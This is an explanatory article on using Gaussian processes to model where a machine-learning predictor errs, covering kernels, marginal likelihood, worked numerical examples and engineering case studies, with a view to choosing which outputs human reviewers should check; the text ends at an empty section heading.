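# Gaussian process models of where a predictor errs, and their use in human oversight

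## Background: clustered errors, scarce reviewers and Gaussian processes

A machine-learning model that performs well on average can still fail badly on one kind of input. A second model, trained on a record of the first model's mistakes, can learn where they occur and estimate how large an error to expect on an unchecked case. A Gaussian process suits this job because it also measures how much evidence supports each estimate. Supervisors can use the expected error and the strength of the evidence to decide which of the first model's outputs to review.

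The first model, the *predictor*, is usually left unchanged, because the aim is to learn about its mistakes, not to retrain it. Its *residual* on one case is the true value minus the predicted value. A predictor that forecasts a six-day hospital stay for a patient who stays nine days has a residual of +3. A *loss* ignores the sign and measures only how bad the prediction was. In the hospital case, it could be the absolute residual, 3. In a yes-or-no task, the loss is typically 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The second model, the *error model*, learns from recorded residuals or losses.

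### Right 95% of the time

Claros Olivares (2020), in *Synergistic Human-Machine Prediction*, gives a minimal example of clustered errors. The inputs are points on a line between 0 and 1, and each point belongs to one of two classes. The predictor can only cut the line once and assign a class to each side. The best cut gets 95% of cases right, but a short stretch on one side of it belongs to the other class, and the predictor is wrong there almost every time. Out of 1,000 cases, it gets about 50 wrong, nearly all of them in that stretch.

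More data won't help, because no single cut can isolate the stretch. A user who sees only the overall figure may well attribute the missing 5% to noise, the misreading that Claros Olivares warns about.

More flexible predictors also have regions where they err often. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, can divide the input space into very small regions. Claros Olivares borrows a contrived case in which the forest makes all its splits in two corners of the input space, because splits there always bring some immediate gain, and never splits the centre. A third of the cases lie in the centre, where the forest does no better than a coin toss, so its overall error rate exceeds one in six.

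Most classifiers produce some measure of confidence, so an obvious way to find errors is to check the cases where confidence is low. Two common measures are the margin, which is the distance from an input to the boundary where the predicted class changes, and the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are nearly even. Both come from the same fitted model that made the mistakes. If the model lacks a boundary that it should have around some region, an input in the middle of that region can be far from every boundary the model does have, and the prediction is then rated as confident.

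This also happens in less artificial settings. In one simulation, Claros Olivares scattered 1,000 training points over a square, with one class mostly inside a circle and the other mostly outside it, and trained a forest of 500 trees. The forest recovered most of the circle but misclassified small patches well away from its edge. On a small real dataset, Social Network Ads, a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide gap on either side) misclassified cases deep inside the regions where it was confident. The regions of error appeared in both the training data and a separate validation set, so the old mistakes carried information about new ones. These examples are low-dimensional so that a reader can see the bad regions in a plot. They show that confident, clustered errors can occur, but not how often they occur in large deployed models.

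### Systematic error and noise

The circle simulation also contains errors that a point's position does not help predict. Claros Olivares assigned the labels at random, giving a point the majority class with probability 0.9 outside the circle and 0.1 inside it. Even a predictor that used the exact circle would therefore get about one case in ten wrong everywhere on the square.

So a residual has two parts. Write $h(x)$ for the predictor's output on input $x$ and $y$ for the true value:

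$$y - h(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon$$

The *systematic error* $f(x)$ depends on the input, and an error model can learn it from enough examples. The *noise* $\varepsilon$ varies unpredictably even between near-identical inputs, and the *noise variance* measures how much.

Which errors count as systematic and which as noise depends on the features the error model is given. Trehan, Carlberg and Durlofsky (2016), in *Error modeling for surrogates of dynamical systems using machine learning*, make the same split for the errors of a surrogate, a fast approximation to a slow simulation, in their case of oil and water flowing underground. Two moments in the simulation can have the same recorded features but different errors. The noise term in their error model accounts for that difference, including the effects of any unrecorded features. Similarly, if a medical classifier does badly on images from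 one particular scanner, those errors are systematic when the record identifies the scanner, but otherwise they may look like random noise across all the images.

The distinction matters because people can check only some of the predictor's outputs. Claros Olivares points out that reviewing every output defeats the purpose of having a predictor. But if people review none, decisions about matters such as cancer risk or the chance that a prisoner will reoffend are left to a process that people often don't fully understand. An organisation therefore has a *review budget*, the share of cases that people can check, and a person or rule must choose which cases to *escalate*, meaning to send to a reviewer instead of acting on the predictor's output.

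With 1,000 cases on the line and 50 mistakes among them, a review budget of 5% covers 50 cases. Fifty cases picked at random will contain 2.5 of the mistakes on average, whereas fifty from the bad stretch will contain nearly all of them. But if the mistakes were noise, spread evenly along the line, no rule based on position could do better than picking at random. Claros Olivares therefore includes a statistical test for that possibility, run on labelled validation cases before anyone relies on the error model.

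### What a Gaussian process is

The unknown is $f$, the systematic error at every possible input, and the record shows it only at scattered points and with noise on top. Infinitely many functions are compatible with such a record. A Gaussian process deals with this by spreading probability over whole functions, some more plausible than others, and the notation for it takes one line:

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{GP}\big(m(x),\, k(x,x')\big)$$

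Here $m$ is the mean function and $k$ is the kernel, and together they fully determine the Gaussian process. In the standard definition, from *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve in several dimensions.

The mean function is the estimate before there is any evidence, and modellers commonly set it to zero. For residuals, this is a mild assumption that the predictor errs upwards as readily as downwards. For losses, it is a stronger assumption, because an expected loss of zero means the predictor makes no mistakes, and the model's estimates will move back towards zero where it has no data.

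The *kernel* sets how strongly the errors at two inputs are related. With the most familiar kernel, the squared exponential, the correlation is close to 1 for nearly identical inputs and falls as they move apart. The *length-scale* sets how fast it falls. The correlation is about 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three, so a recorded mistake has almost no bearing on a case three length-scales away. This approach assumes that similar inputs have similar errors, and the kernel defines what counts as similar.

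Before any errors are on record, the Gaussian process is a *prior* over functions with roughly the right smoothness and size. Conditioning on the record turns it into a *posterior*. The book's chapter *Regression* illustrates this step as drawing random functions from the prior and discarding those that miss the observed points. The remaining functions agree closely near the data and differ more where there is none. At each input, their average is the *posterior mean*, the best estimate of the error there, and their spread is the *posterior variance*. If the records are noisy, functions that pass close to the points are kept too. In practice, no functions need to be drawn, because the algebra of Gaussian distributions gives the posterior directly.

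The length-scale and the noise variance must be chosen or fitted, and a wrong value for one distorts the other. Rasmussen and Williams show this with points generated from a known process with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then fix the length-scale at a wrong value and fit the other settings to the same points. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise falls to 0.00005, and the function swings sharply between neighbouring points with different values. With a length-scale of 3, the fitted noise rises to 0.89, and the model fits a slowly varying curve and treats the remaining variation as noise.

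The second mistake is the worrying one for an error model, because a small region where the predictor fails every time is a sharp local feature. A model with too long a length-scale will flatten that feature and treat what is left over as noise. This is the same misreading as in the one-cut example, but now it comes from a fitted model. The marginal likelihood, a score for how probable the observed data are under given settings, offers some protection. It clearly favoured the true values in the book's example, but that example had a single input dimension and data drawn from a Gaussian process. Records of a predictor's mistakes are not guaranteed to have either property.

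### Uncertainty that labels remove, and uncertainty that they don't

An error model's prediction for a new case can be uncertain because the model has few labelled examples of similar cases, or because similar cases have different outcomes. More labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. The machine-learning literature usually calls the first kind *epistemic* and the second *aleatoric*.

In the example of the square with the circle, suppose a predictor has the circle exactly right, so that one case in ten is wrong purely by chance, and we want to estimate the error rate in a small patch of the square. Ten labelled cases give an estimate with a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, which is barely precise enough to tell a good patch from a mediocre one. A thousand cases reduce the standard error to about one point. We then know the error rate well, but we are as uncertain as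 we were at the start about whether the next case will be wrong.

A Gaussian process model has separate terms for uncertainty about $f$ and noise in the observed errors. The posterior variance describes the remaining uncertainty about $f$, and a range for the next observed error must also include the noise variance. In the standard setting, with Gaussian noise and fixed kernel settings, another observation can never raise the posterior variance at any input. *Regression* leaves the proof as an exercise and cautions that the result doesn't hold for other kinds of model. Additional labels don't change the noise variance.

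High total uncertainty is therefore ambiguous for oversight. If it comes from a lack of recorded cases, a reviewer's answer fixes one case and also improves the estimates for its neighbours. If it comes from noise, the answer fixes at most that one case, and only if the reviewer knows something that isn't in the inputs.

### Kriging, model discrepancy and the 2006 textbook

The method is older than machine learning. Wiener and Kolmogorov worked out the basic theory for time series in the 1940s. In South Africa, the mining engineer Danie Krige wanted to estimate the gold content of a whole reef from a handful of boreholes. In the 1960s, the French mathematician Georges Matheron turned Krige's approach into a general theory and named it kriging. Mapping a predictor's errors for oversight is a similar problem to mapping ore, because in both cases samples are hard to get and nearby samples resemble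 each other.

Researchers have also long fitted Gaussian processes to the errors of other models. In 1975, Blight and Ott fitted a polynomial to their data and used a Gaussian process for the residuals, according to the historical notes in *Regression*.

The closest ancestor of today's error models is the method in Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001). Scientists who use a large simulation usually have to tune some of its settings to field measurements, and they used to do this by whatever means worked and then treat the tuned values as known. Kennedy and O'Hagan carried the remaining uncertainty about the settings through to the forecast. They also added a correction for the mismatch that persists even at the best settings, which statisticians call *model discrepancy*, and gave it a Gaussian process prior. They tried the method on data from a release of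 radiation at Tomsk. *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) notes that when the simulation's settings are already fixed, this scheme reduces to the simulation's output plus discrepancy plus random error. Replacing the simulation with a trained predictor gives the equation for $y - h(x)$ given earlier.

Rasmussen and Williams combined these ideas in a 2006 book for machine-learning readers. The book remains a standard reference, and Broderick (2026) quotes its definition of a Gaussian process in a tutorial, remarking that the idea is much older. The discrepancy term is also still used. *Bayesian Calibration and Model Assessment of Cell Migration Dynamics* (2025), for example, applies it to a model of how cells move.

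*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard the Kennedy and O'Hagan framework as a gold standard for predicting within the range of the data, but that it has a well-known problem when the goal is to learn the model's settings. A poor fit may come from wrong settings or from a wrong model, and no amount of data can separate the two without further assumptions. A frozen predictor avoids this problem because nobody is trying to infer its parameters. Systematic error still has to be separated from noise, and the result can depend on the length-scale.

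## How scattered errors become an estimate for every input

An error model starts from a list of inputs, each paired with the error the predictor made on it. Most of the inputs the predictor will receive are not on the list. Estimating the error for every input takes four steps: collecting the errors, choosing a kernel, setting its parameters and computing the posterior mean. Standard software handles the last two. Deciding which errors to collect needs more thought, because a bad choice can ruin the model.

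### Which errors go on the record

Errors are easiest to collect on the predictor's own training data, where the true answers are already available, but a flexible predictor may have fitted those answers almost perfectly. The extreme case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training case. It is never wrong on its own training data, because the closest case to each input is that same input. Outside the circle in the earlier simulation, one point in ten carries the minority label at random. For a new point there, the copied label and the true label are separate random draws, so they disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. An error model trained on the classifier's training-data errors would put the error rate there at zero.

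Training errors can even rank inputs backwards, making a predictor look most accurate where it is least reliable. In ordinary linear regression, each training case has a *leverage* $h$ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the fitted value at that input depends on the case's own label. Isolated inputs have high leverage. If the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the training residual at an input has variance $\sigma^2(1-h)$, while the error on a new case at the same input has variance $\sigma^2(1+h)$. With a leverage of 0.9, these variances are $0.1\sigma^2$ and $1.9\sigma^2$.

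Held-out data avoid both problems but use up labelled cases that could have trained the predictor. Cross-validation reduces this loss. An analyst trains five copies of the predictor, each on a different four-fifths of the data, and records each copy's errors on the remaining fifth. The copies have slightly less training data than the real predictor, so these errors tend to be slightly higher than its own. For oversight, overestimating error is safer than underestimating it.

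Some published error models use training errors anyway. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks through Residuals*, Mallanna, Thakur and colleagues (2024) fitted Gaussian processes to a neural network's residuals on its training set. Adding the estimated residual to the network's output lowered the average error on all nine of their public datasets, by about half on one and by almost nothing on several others. They stress that the network must not have overfitted, since the Gaussian processes have no errors to learn from once the training residuals have shrunk to zero.

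### Setting the kernel

Take the smallest record that shows anything useful, two held-out cases with a residual of 0.2 at $x=0$ and a residual of 1.0 at $x=1$. The predictor was too low both times, and further off at the second input. With the squared exponential kernel, the assumed covariance between the systematic errors at two inputs is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

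Here $\ell$ is the length-scale, and $s^2$, the *signal variance*, sets how large the systematic errors typically are.

This kernel produces very smooth functions, while kernels in the Matérn family allow rougher ones. When inputs have several features, each feature can have its own length-scale, so that the estimated error can change quickly with a patient's age and slowly with their height. In *Gaussian-process surrogate indicators for residual-based adaptive GMsFEM*, a study of adaptive simulation, Liu, Chung and Wang (2026) tried two Matérn kernels with a separate length-scale for each of six features. They caution that the fitted scales don't prove that any feature is irrelevant.

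Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, warn against choosing the smoothest kernel just because smoother kernels can give smaller posterior standard deviations from the same data. A smoother kernel typically admits fewer functions, and if the true function is rougher than the kernel assumes, the reported uncertainty may no longer have its usual meaning.

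The length-scale, signal variance and noise variance still need values. The usual method is to choose the settings that maximise the marginal likelihood, or in practice its logarithm:

$$\log p(\mathbf{r}\mid\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{r}^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{r} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|K+\sigma^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}$ lists the $n$ recorded errors minus the prior mean. The matrix $K$ holds the kernel's value for every pair of recorded inputs, and $\theta$ stands for all the settings. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ appears only on the diagonal because the noise in each record is independent of the noise in the others.

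Rasmussen (2022) describes the formula as a data fit plus a complexity penalty in his lecture slides, *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*. The first term favors settings that make the recorded errors unsurprising. It becomes strongly negative when two inputs that the kernel treats as near-identical have very different errors. The second term favors settings that permit fewer patterns of error. The determinant is large when the settings permit many patterns, and because the total probability is fixed, those settings must give each pattern less probability. The last term depends only on the number of records, so it doesn't affect the choice of settings.

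The figures below compare three length-scales for the two residuals, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. All figures are rounded, and the sums omit the constant last term.

| Length-scale | Correlation between the two errors | Data fit | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.004 | −0.47 | −0.10 | −0.57 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.54 | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.21 | +0.58 | −0.64 |

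With a length-scale of 3, the two errors should be almost equal, but they are 0.2 and 1.0, so the fit is worse. With a length-scale of 0.3, the errors are treated as nearly unrelated, which is consistent with these values but would fit almost any other pair just as well. The observed errors are most probable with a length-scale of 1, though only about 1.1 times as probable as with 0.3 and about 1.2 times as probable as with 3. Two errors are too few to determine the length-scale, and fitted settings can remain unreliable even with considerably larger samples.

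A real error model may have a dozen settings, and trying every combination of ten values for each would take a trillion fits. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, gives the derivative of the score in closed form, so an optimiser can adjust all the settings at once by following the slope. The search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so people commonly run it from several starting points.

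Rasmussen's slides describe the preference for simpler explanations as automatic and say that it avoids overfitting. The blog post *Rasmussen and Williams never said that Gaussian processes resolve the problem* (2018) cautions that overfitting or underfitting remains a worry to the extent that the prior differs from the distribution of cases on which the model will be judged. Such a difference is plausible for records of a predictor's mistakes. A kernel with a single length-scale can't describe both a small region of constant failure and the accurate regions around it, and the marginal likelihood will only find the best compromise among the functions that the kernel allows.

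### From two residuals to a curve

With the settings fixed, the posterior mean at any input is a weighted sum of the recorded errors. For a prior mean of zero,

$$\bar f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, r_i, \qquad \mathbf{w}(x) = (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x)$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel's value between the new input and each recorded one. Records close to $x$ have large entries in $\mathbf{k}(x)$ and so tend to get more weight. The inverse matrix then adjusts for overlap between records. Fifty near-identical cases on one side of $x$ don't simply outvote a single case on the other side, because they share their weight.

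For the two residuals, with length-scale 1, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, the matrix to invert is

$$K+\sigma^2 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.607 \\ 0.607 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $x=0.5$, halfway between the records, both entries of $\mathbf{k}(x)$ are 0.882. Multiplying by the inverse gives each record a weight of 0.517, so the posterior mean is 0.517 × 0.2 + 0.517 × 1.0, or about 0.62. The same calculation works at any other input.

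| Input $x$ | Weight on the residual 0.2 | Weight on the residual 1.0 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.869 | 0.072 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.869 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.260 | 0.695 | 0.64 |
| 4 | −0.008 | 0.014 | 0.01 |

At $x=1$ the estimate is 0.88, although the recorded residual there is 1.0, because the model treats part of that residual as noise. A larger noise variance would lower the estimate further. In the estimate at $x=2$, the more distant record, at $x=0$, has a negative weight. The residuals rose between 0 and 1, and a lower residual at 0 would have meant a steeper rise and so a higher estimate at 2. The weights also needn't add up to one.

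The estimate of 0.01 at $x=4$ is dangerous because the nearest record is three length-scales away, so the estimate is close to the prior mean, which the modeller set to zero. Someone reading only the posterior mean would conclude that the predictor is almost perfect there, and a rule that escalates the cases with the highest estimated error would put this case last. If the modeller had chosen a prior mean of 0.6, the average of the two residuals, then with the same records the estimate at $x=4$ would jump from 0.01 to 0.61, while the estimate at $x=0.5$ would barely move, from 0.62 to 0.60. The posterior variance does distinguish the two inputs, since it is about 0.09 at $x=0.5$ and almost 1 at $x=4$.

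If the record holds losses, the average loss on held-out data is a better default than zero. An input unlike any on record then gets the predictor's usual loss as its estimate, rather than zero. Liu and colleagues fit a constant mean together with the kernel settings, which has a similar effect.

### Signed errors, error sizes and right-or-wrong labels

The two-point example used signed residuals. Their advantage is that adding the posterior mean to the predictor's output removes the expected error. Drohmann and Carlberg (2014) made this correction in *The ROMES method for statistical modeling of reduced-order-model error*. A reduced-order model replaces a slow physical simulation with a much smaller system of equations, and ROMES (reduced-order model error surrogates) uses a Gaussian process to model the resulting error. When they tested it on heat flow through a block of nine materials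 with varying properties, the correction could improve the reduced-order model's accuracy by an order of magnitude.

Signed errors can cancel each other out. Suppose the residuals in some region alternate between +3 and −3. A smooth curve through them runs close to zero, just as it would in a region where the predictor is always right. The correction therefore barely changes the predictions, and the posterior mean gives no reason to review these cases, although every one is off by 3.

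Absolute or squared errors don't cancel. In the alternating region the absolute error is 3 everywhere and the squared error is 9, and an error model fitted to either will report the problem. What they lose is the kind of problem. In terms of the systematic error $f(x)$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$ at an input, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-h(x))^2\right] = f(x)^2 + \sigma^2(x)$$

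A region where every residual is +3 has a squared error of 9, as does a region where residuals alternate between +3 and −3. In the first region, adding 3 to each output would fix every case, so nobody would need to review them. In the second, no correction based on the same features can help, but a reviewer with extra information might.

A second Gaussian process for the noise level distinguishes the alternating region from the constant one. Mallanna and colleagues fit one process to the mean residual and another to the logarithm of the noise variance, so the noise can vary with the input (*heteroscedastic* noise). Using the logarithm guarantees a positive variance. The alternating region then has a mean of 0 and a noise variance of 9, while the constant region has a mean of 3 and a noise variance near 0. The method builds on RIO, an earlier method that puts a single Gaussian process on a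 network's residuals.

Mallanna and colleagues found that the second process barely changed the accuracy of the corrected predictions compared with a single process on the same residuals, but it did improve the predicted spread. The two-process model gave higher probability to the values that actually occurred on eight of the nine datasets, and lower probability on the other, a wine-quality dataset. The extra process can therefore be worth having when the size of the errors matters, but it can also make the model worse. It also requires more computation, because the two processes together have no exact posterior and the researchers had to approximate it.

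Error sizes can't be negative and are often skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones, whereas a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise allows negative values and implies symmetric scatter. Drohmann and Carlberg therefore model the logarithm of non-negative errors. The fast model in their study has a guaranteed upper bound on its error, which is usually far too high, but by a fairly stable factor. If the bound is always between 10 and 100 times the true error, the spread in the raw errors grows with the bound, but on a logarithmic scale the errors stay within a band of constant width, so a single noise variance is enough. A record that contains errors of exactly zero needs adjustment first, because zero has no logarithm.

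The logarithm also complicates the last step, because a bell curve on the log scale becomes a skewed distribution on the original scale, whose mode, median and mean differ. If the log error has a standard deviation of 1 and the median error is 1, the most probable error is 0.37 and the average error is 1.65. Drohmann and Carlberg use the mode when they need a single number, which suits someone who wants the most likely value. An organisation whose losses are proportional to the size of the error should use the average, which in this example is about four and a half times the mode.

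Another option is to fit the relative error. A residual of 5 matters far more on a bill of 10 than on a bill of 10,000. Trehan and colleagues tried several targets for their oil-and-water simulations. They included the error divided by the true value because relative errors usually fall in a narrower range. Since the true value of a new case is unknown, they recover the error by multiplying the prediction by $\delta/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the estimated relative error. The result is sensitive to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is large. For a prediction of 10, raising $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the implied error from 10 to 15.

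For many predictors, the record shows only whether each answer was right or wrong. The natural model is a probability of error that varies smoothly with the input. A Gaussian process supplies a function that can take any value, and a fixed S-shaped curve converts that value to a probability between 0 and 1. Each label is then a coin toss with that probability, which gives a *Bernoulli likelihood*. The exact formulas do not apply to such labels. The textbook chapter *gaussian processes* explains that they cover exact observations and additive Gaussian noise.

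Two approximations are common. The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the most probable function and sets its width from the curvature at that peak. Expectation propagation replaces each label's contribution with a Gaussian, then adjusts these Gaussians one at a time until swapping any of them for the exact contribution would leave the mean and variance unchanged. It is usually more accurate but slower.

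A shortcut is to treat the labels 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers and apply the exact formulas. The estimates can then fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the assumption of constant noise is wrong, because a label that is 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. That is about 0.05 where the predictor errs 5% of the time and 0.25 where it errs half the time. The shortcut may be good enough if the estimates are only used to rank cases for review. If a policy requires escalating every case with more than a 10% chance of error, the estimated probabilities have to be accurate, and the Bernoulli model is the safer choice.

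Whatever the target, the theory can't guarantee that the fitted distribution describes the errors. Drohmann and Carlberg acknowledge this about their own choices and require a check on separate data. They take intervals that should contain a given share of errors, say 90%, and count how many errors from points outside the training set fall inside. An error model for oversight needs the same check, using labelled cases that neither the predictor nor the error model has used.

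### Whether a Gaussian process is the natural tool

A Gaussian process is only one way to smooth recorded errors, and its posterior mean isn't even unique to it. *Kernel ridge regression* involves no probability at all. It looks for a function that passes close to the recorded errors without being too rough, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-r_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_k^2$$

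The norm $\lVert f\rVert_k$ measures roughness as defined by the kernel, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The solution is the same weighted sum as before, with $n\lambda$ in place of the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so the two are identical when $\lambda=\sigma^2/n$. Kanagawa and colleagues trace this result to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. In the two-point example, $\lambda=0.05$ gives the same curve, including the misleading 0.01 at $x=4$.

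Simpler methods can also map errors. A nearest-neighbour error model would estimate 1.0 at $x=4$, the residual of the closest record, and would keep estimating 1.0 for inputs even farther away. That estimate is no better founded than 0.01, although it happens to be cautious. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, also extend a constant value beyond the edge of the data, but they handle abrupt changes well. In the one-cut example, a tree can isolate the bad stretch with two splits, whereas a squared exponential kernel has to blur the edges or shorten its length-scale everywhere.

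Trees also work better with many features. ROMES requires the user to choose a small number of informative features by hand. Trehan and colleagues switched to random forests and LASSO, a form of linear regression that discards unhelpful features, so that they could supply a large set and let the fit select from it. The later ROMES paper *Statistical closure modeling for reduced-order models of stationary systems* (2019) kept the Gaussian process because it gives a low-variance statistical model of the error from relatively little training data. Both choices look sensible given the groups' different constraints. The Gaussian process seems the better choice when labelled errors are scarce and a few good features are known, while a tree-based model is worth testing on held-out data when there are plenty of errors and hundreds of candidate features.

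The online textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* calls the method "nearly unbeatable" when the relationship is fairly smooth and the signal is strong relative to the noise, and adds that it sometimes does well even otherwise. In records of errors, the signal may be weak, because a good predictor has already explained most of what its inputs can explain, and the remainder can be mostly noise. As a predictor improves, its errors therefore become harder to model, and any flexible smoother gives less information beyond the average error rate.

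A Gaussian process is distinctive because it derives the smoothed estimate, the noise level and the uncertainty about the estimate from a single set of assumptions, and fits them together using one score. A forest or a boosted model needs an extra device for its uncertainty, such as refitting on resampled data. But kernel ridge regression, which is not probabilistic, can use the same measure of uncertainty as a Gaussian process. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior variance plus the noise variance equals the square of the largest error that kernel ridge regression could make on any function of a certain limited roughness. Treating the estimate, noise level and uncertainty jointly also has a drawback, because a badly chosen kernel spoils all three.

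Computation time is a more practical limit. Exact inference takes time proportional to the cube of the number of records, so ten times as many records take about a thousand times as long. Mallanna and colleagues avoid this by using a small set of representative points, called inducing points, in place of the full set of records.

### Error models in engineering in 2026

Engineers still fit Gaussian processes to the errors of other models, and three studies from 2026 use the output in different ways. In *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a controller called Polyphony that adjusts nine network settings to keep the slowest data transfers within agreed limits. It relies on a fast simulator to predict the effect of each setting. The better of their two simulators was off by about 18% on average. When they applied the configuration with the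 best predicted results, all three classes of traffic missed their limits, even though another configuration would have met all three.

Polyphony therefore measures the real network after each change, records the gap between the measured score and the simulated one, and fits a Gaussian process to the gaps. The posterior mean corrects the simulated score. The controller then chooses the setting with the greatest expected improvement, which depends on both the posterior mean and the variance, while staying close to settings that have already worked. On a five-machine testbed, Polyphony met the strictest set of limits within 9.5 minutes, while a competing method that learns without a simulator failed to meet them in an hour. Polyphony also failed to meet them in an hour when it used the worse simulator, which was off by 62% on average. That simulator was also much slower, so the result doesn't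 show how much of the failure came from its errors. The rest of the evaluation used simulated networks, not a production data centre.

Zhao and colleagues fit the gap instead of the network's behaviour because the gap is "typically smoother and smaller in magnitude". Drohmann and Carlberg found the opposite for reduced-order models, whose errors oscillated so quickly with the nine inputs that a Gaussian process on those inputs worked poorly. They instead used features that took little extra computation to get from the reduced-order model, such as how far its solution was from satisfying the original equations. Both findings are plausible, because a predictor that captures the complicated part of a problem leaves a simple remainder to model, but an approximation can also introduce complicated errors of its own. It makes sense to check on held-out data whether a particular predictor's errors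 are smooth before trusting a smooth kernel.

Polyphony keeps a new measurement only if the setting is unlike those already on record or the Gaussian process predicted the outcome badly, because near-duplicate inputs make the matrix in the posterior formulas numerically unstable. Copying that rule in an error model for oversight would be risky. Among cases similar to those already on record, it would keep only the ones the Gaussian process predicted badly, which would tend to exaggerate the noise.

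Sometimes the supposedly true values are themselves wrong. Neogi, Forde and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic multi-fidelity learning of quasiparticle and excitonic properties*, study two-layer semiconductors using computationally demanding quantum calculations, some of which finish normally but return numerically unreliable results. A language model reviews diagnostic data on suspicious calculations and gives each a trust score, and those with lower scores count for less in training. A neural network then transfers information from less demanding calculations to accurate ones, and a Gaussian process corrects the remaining structured errors and supplies uncertainty bands. The corrected values agreed with the high-accuracy references substantially better with the screening than without it.

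Human reviewers make mistakes, and a Gaussian process can allow for doubtful reviews by giving each record its own noise variance. This requires someone to know which reviews are doubtful. In the two-point example, raising the noise variance of the record at $x=1$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the estimate at $x=0.5$ from 0.62 to 0.37.

Of the three studies, the one by Liu and colleagues is the closest to allocating a review budget. Their simulation divides a region into neighbourhoods, ranks them by an error indicator, and adds detail to the highest-ranked ones that together account for a set share of the indicator total. Computing the indicators exactly is slow, so a Gaussian process estimates them from six simple features. On held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, the simulations improved about as fast as with exact indicators, and the indicator step ran 2.0 to 2.1 times faster.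 The speed-up doesn't include the time to generate training data and fit the model.

Their algorithm uses only the posterior mean, and they leave the use of the variance to future work. The posterior mean can fall below zero even though an indicator is never negative, so their mathematical analysis has to assume that it doesn't. They note that their estimates are algebraically the same as those of kernel ridge regression. They used the marginal likelihood to set the kernel's parameters, and after that the ranking gave no extra priority to neighbourhoods unlike any in the training data.

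## What the error model sees: inputs, outputs and internal features

Liu and colleagues described each neighbourhood of their simulation with six numbers, so two neighbourhoods with the same six numbers got the same estimate, however much they differed otherwise. Every error model has this limit, because the kernel compares descriptions of cases. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that describes input $x$, the kernel has the form

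$$k(x,x') = \kappa\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

When two inputs share a description, their posterior means are equal, and so are their posterior variances.

Errors that depend on an unrecorded feature therefore look like noise, as in the earlier scanner example. Suppose a predictor of the length of hospital stays is correct for ward A and two days too low for ward B, and the wards have the same number of patients. An error model that doesn't have the ward as an input will estimate that every prediction is one day too low.

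The error model can use the ward as a feature even if the predictor never received it. Adding such features is one of the few ways to give an error model information that the predictor lacked, so it makes sense to store more about each case than the predictor uses.

### What each kind of feature can separate

Raw inputs keep every distinction that was available to the predictor, but a kernel depends on distances, and distances between raw inputs may have little to do with errors. A photograph shifted by a few pixels can be further from the original, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of someone else against the same background. A standard kernel on pixels would then treat errors on the two different people as more closely related than errors on the original and its shifted copy.

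The predictor's output is often a single number, so it is easy to model the error as a function of it. Suppose a predictor pulls its forecasts towards the average, so that patients with a four-day forecast stay two days on average, and patients with an eight-day forecast stay ten. The residual then depends only on the forecast, and a few dozen records are enough to estimate the curve. But an error model that uses only the output must predict the same error for any two patients with a six-day forecast. Similarly, confidence alone can't reveal the regions Claros Olivares found where the predictor is confident but wrong.

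Internal features are the values a neural network computes between its input and its output. They add no information about a case beyond what the input contains, but they can change which cases are close together. Two photographs of similar faces may be far apart as pixels and close in a late layer. However, a network discards distinctions it didn't need in training. If it has discarded the difference between two scanners, a kernel on its late layers can't recover that difference. In extreme cases, very different inputs produce almost the same features. Using internal features also requires access to the network's workings, and someone has to recompute them for the whole record after any retraining.

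A kernel can combine several kinds of feature, and how it combines them affects the model's predictions. Suppose the record contains one case with a residual of 1.0, the total signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The table gives the posterior mean for new cases whose input and output are each either identical to the recorded ones or many length-scales away. The sum kernel splits the signal variance equally between input and output.

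| New case | Input kernel | Output kernel | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, same output | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Distant input, same output | 0 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Same input, distant output | 0.91 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Distant input, distant output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a sum, similarity in either respect is enough for one case to inform another. With a product, both are necessary, so the estimates are more specific but each needs records of its own. (A deterministic predictor can't give different outputs for the same input, so the third row stands for inputs that are very close together.)

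### RIO and its combined kernel

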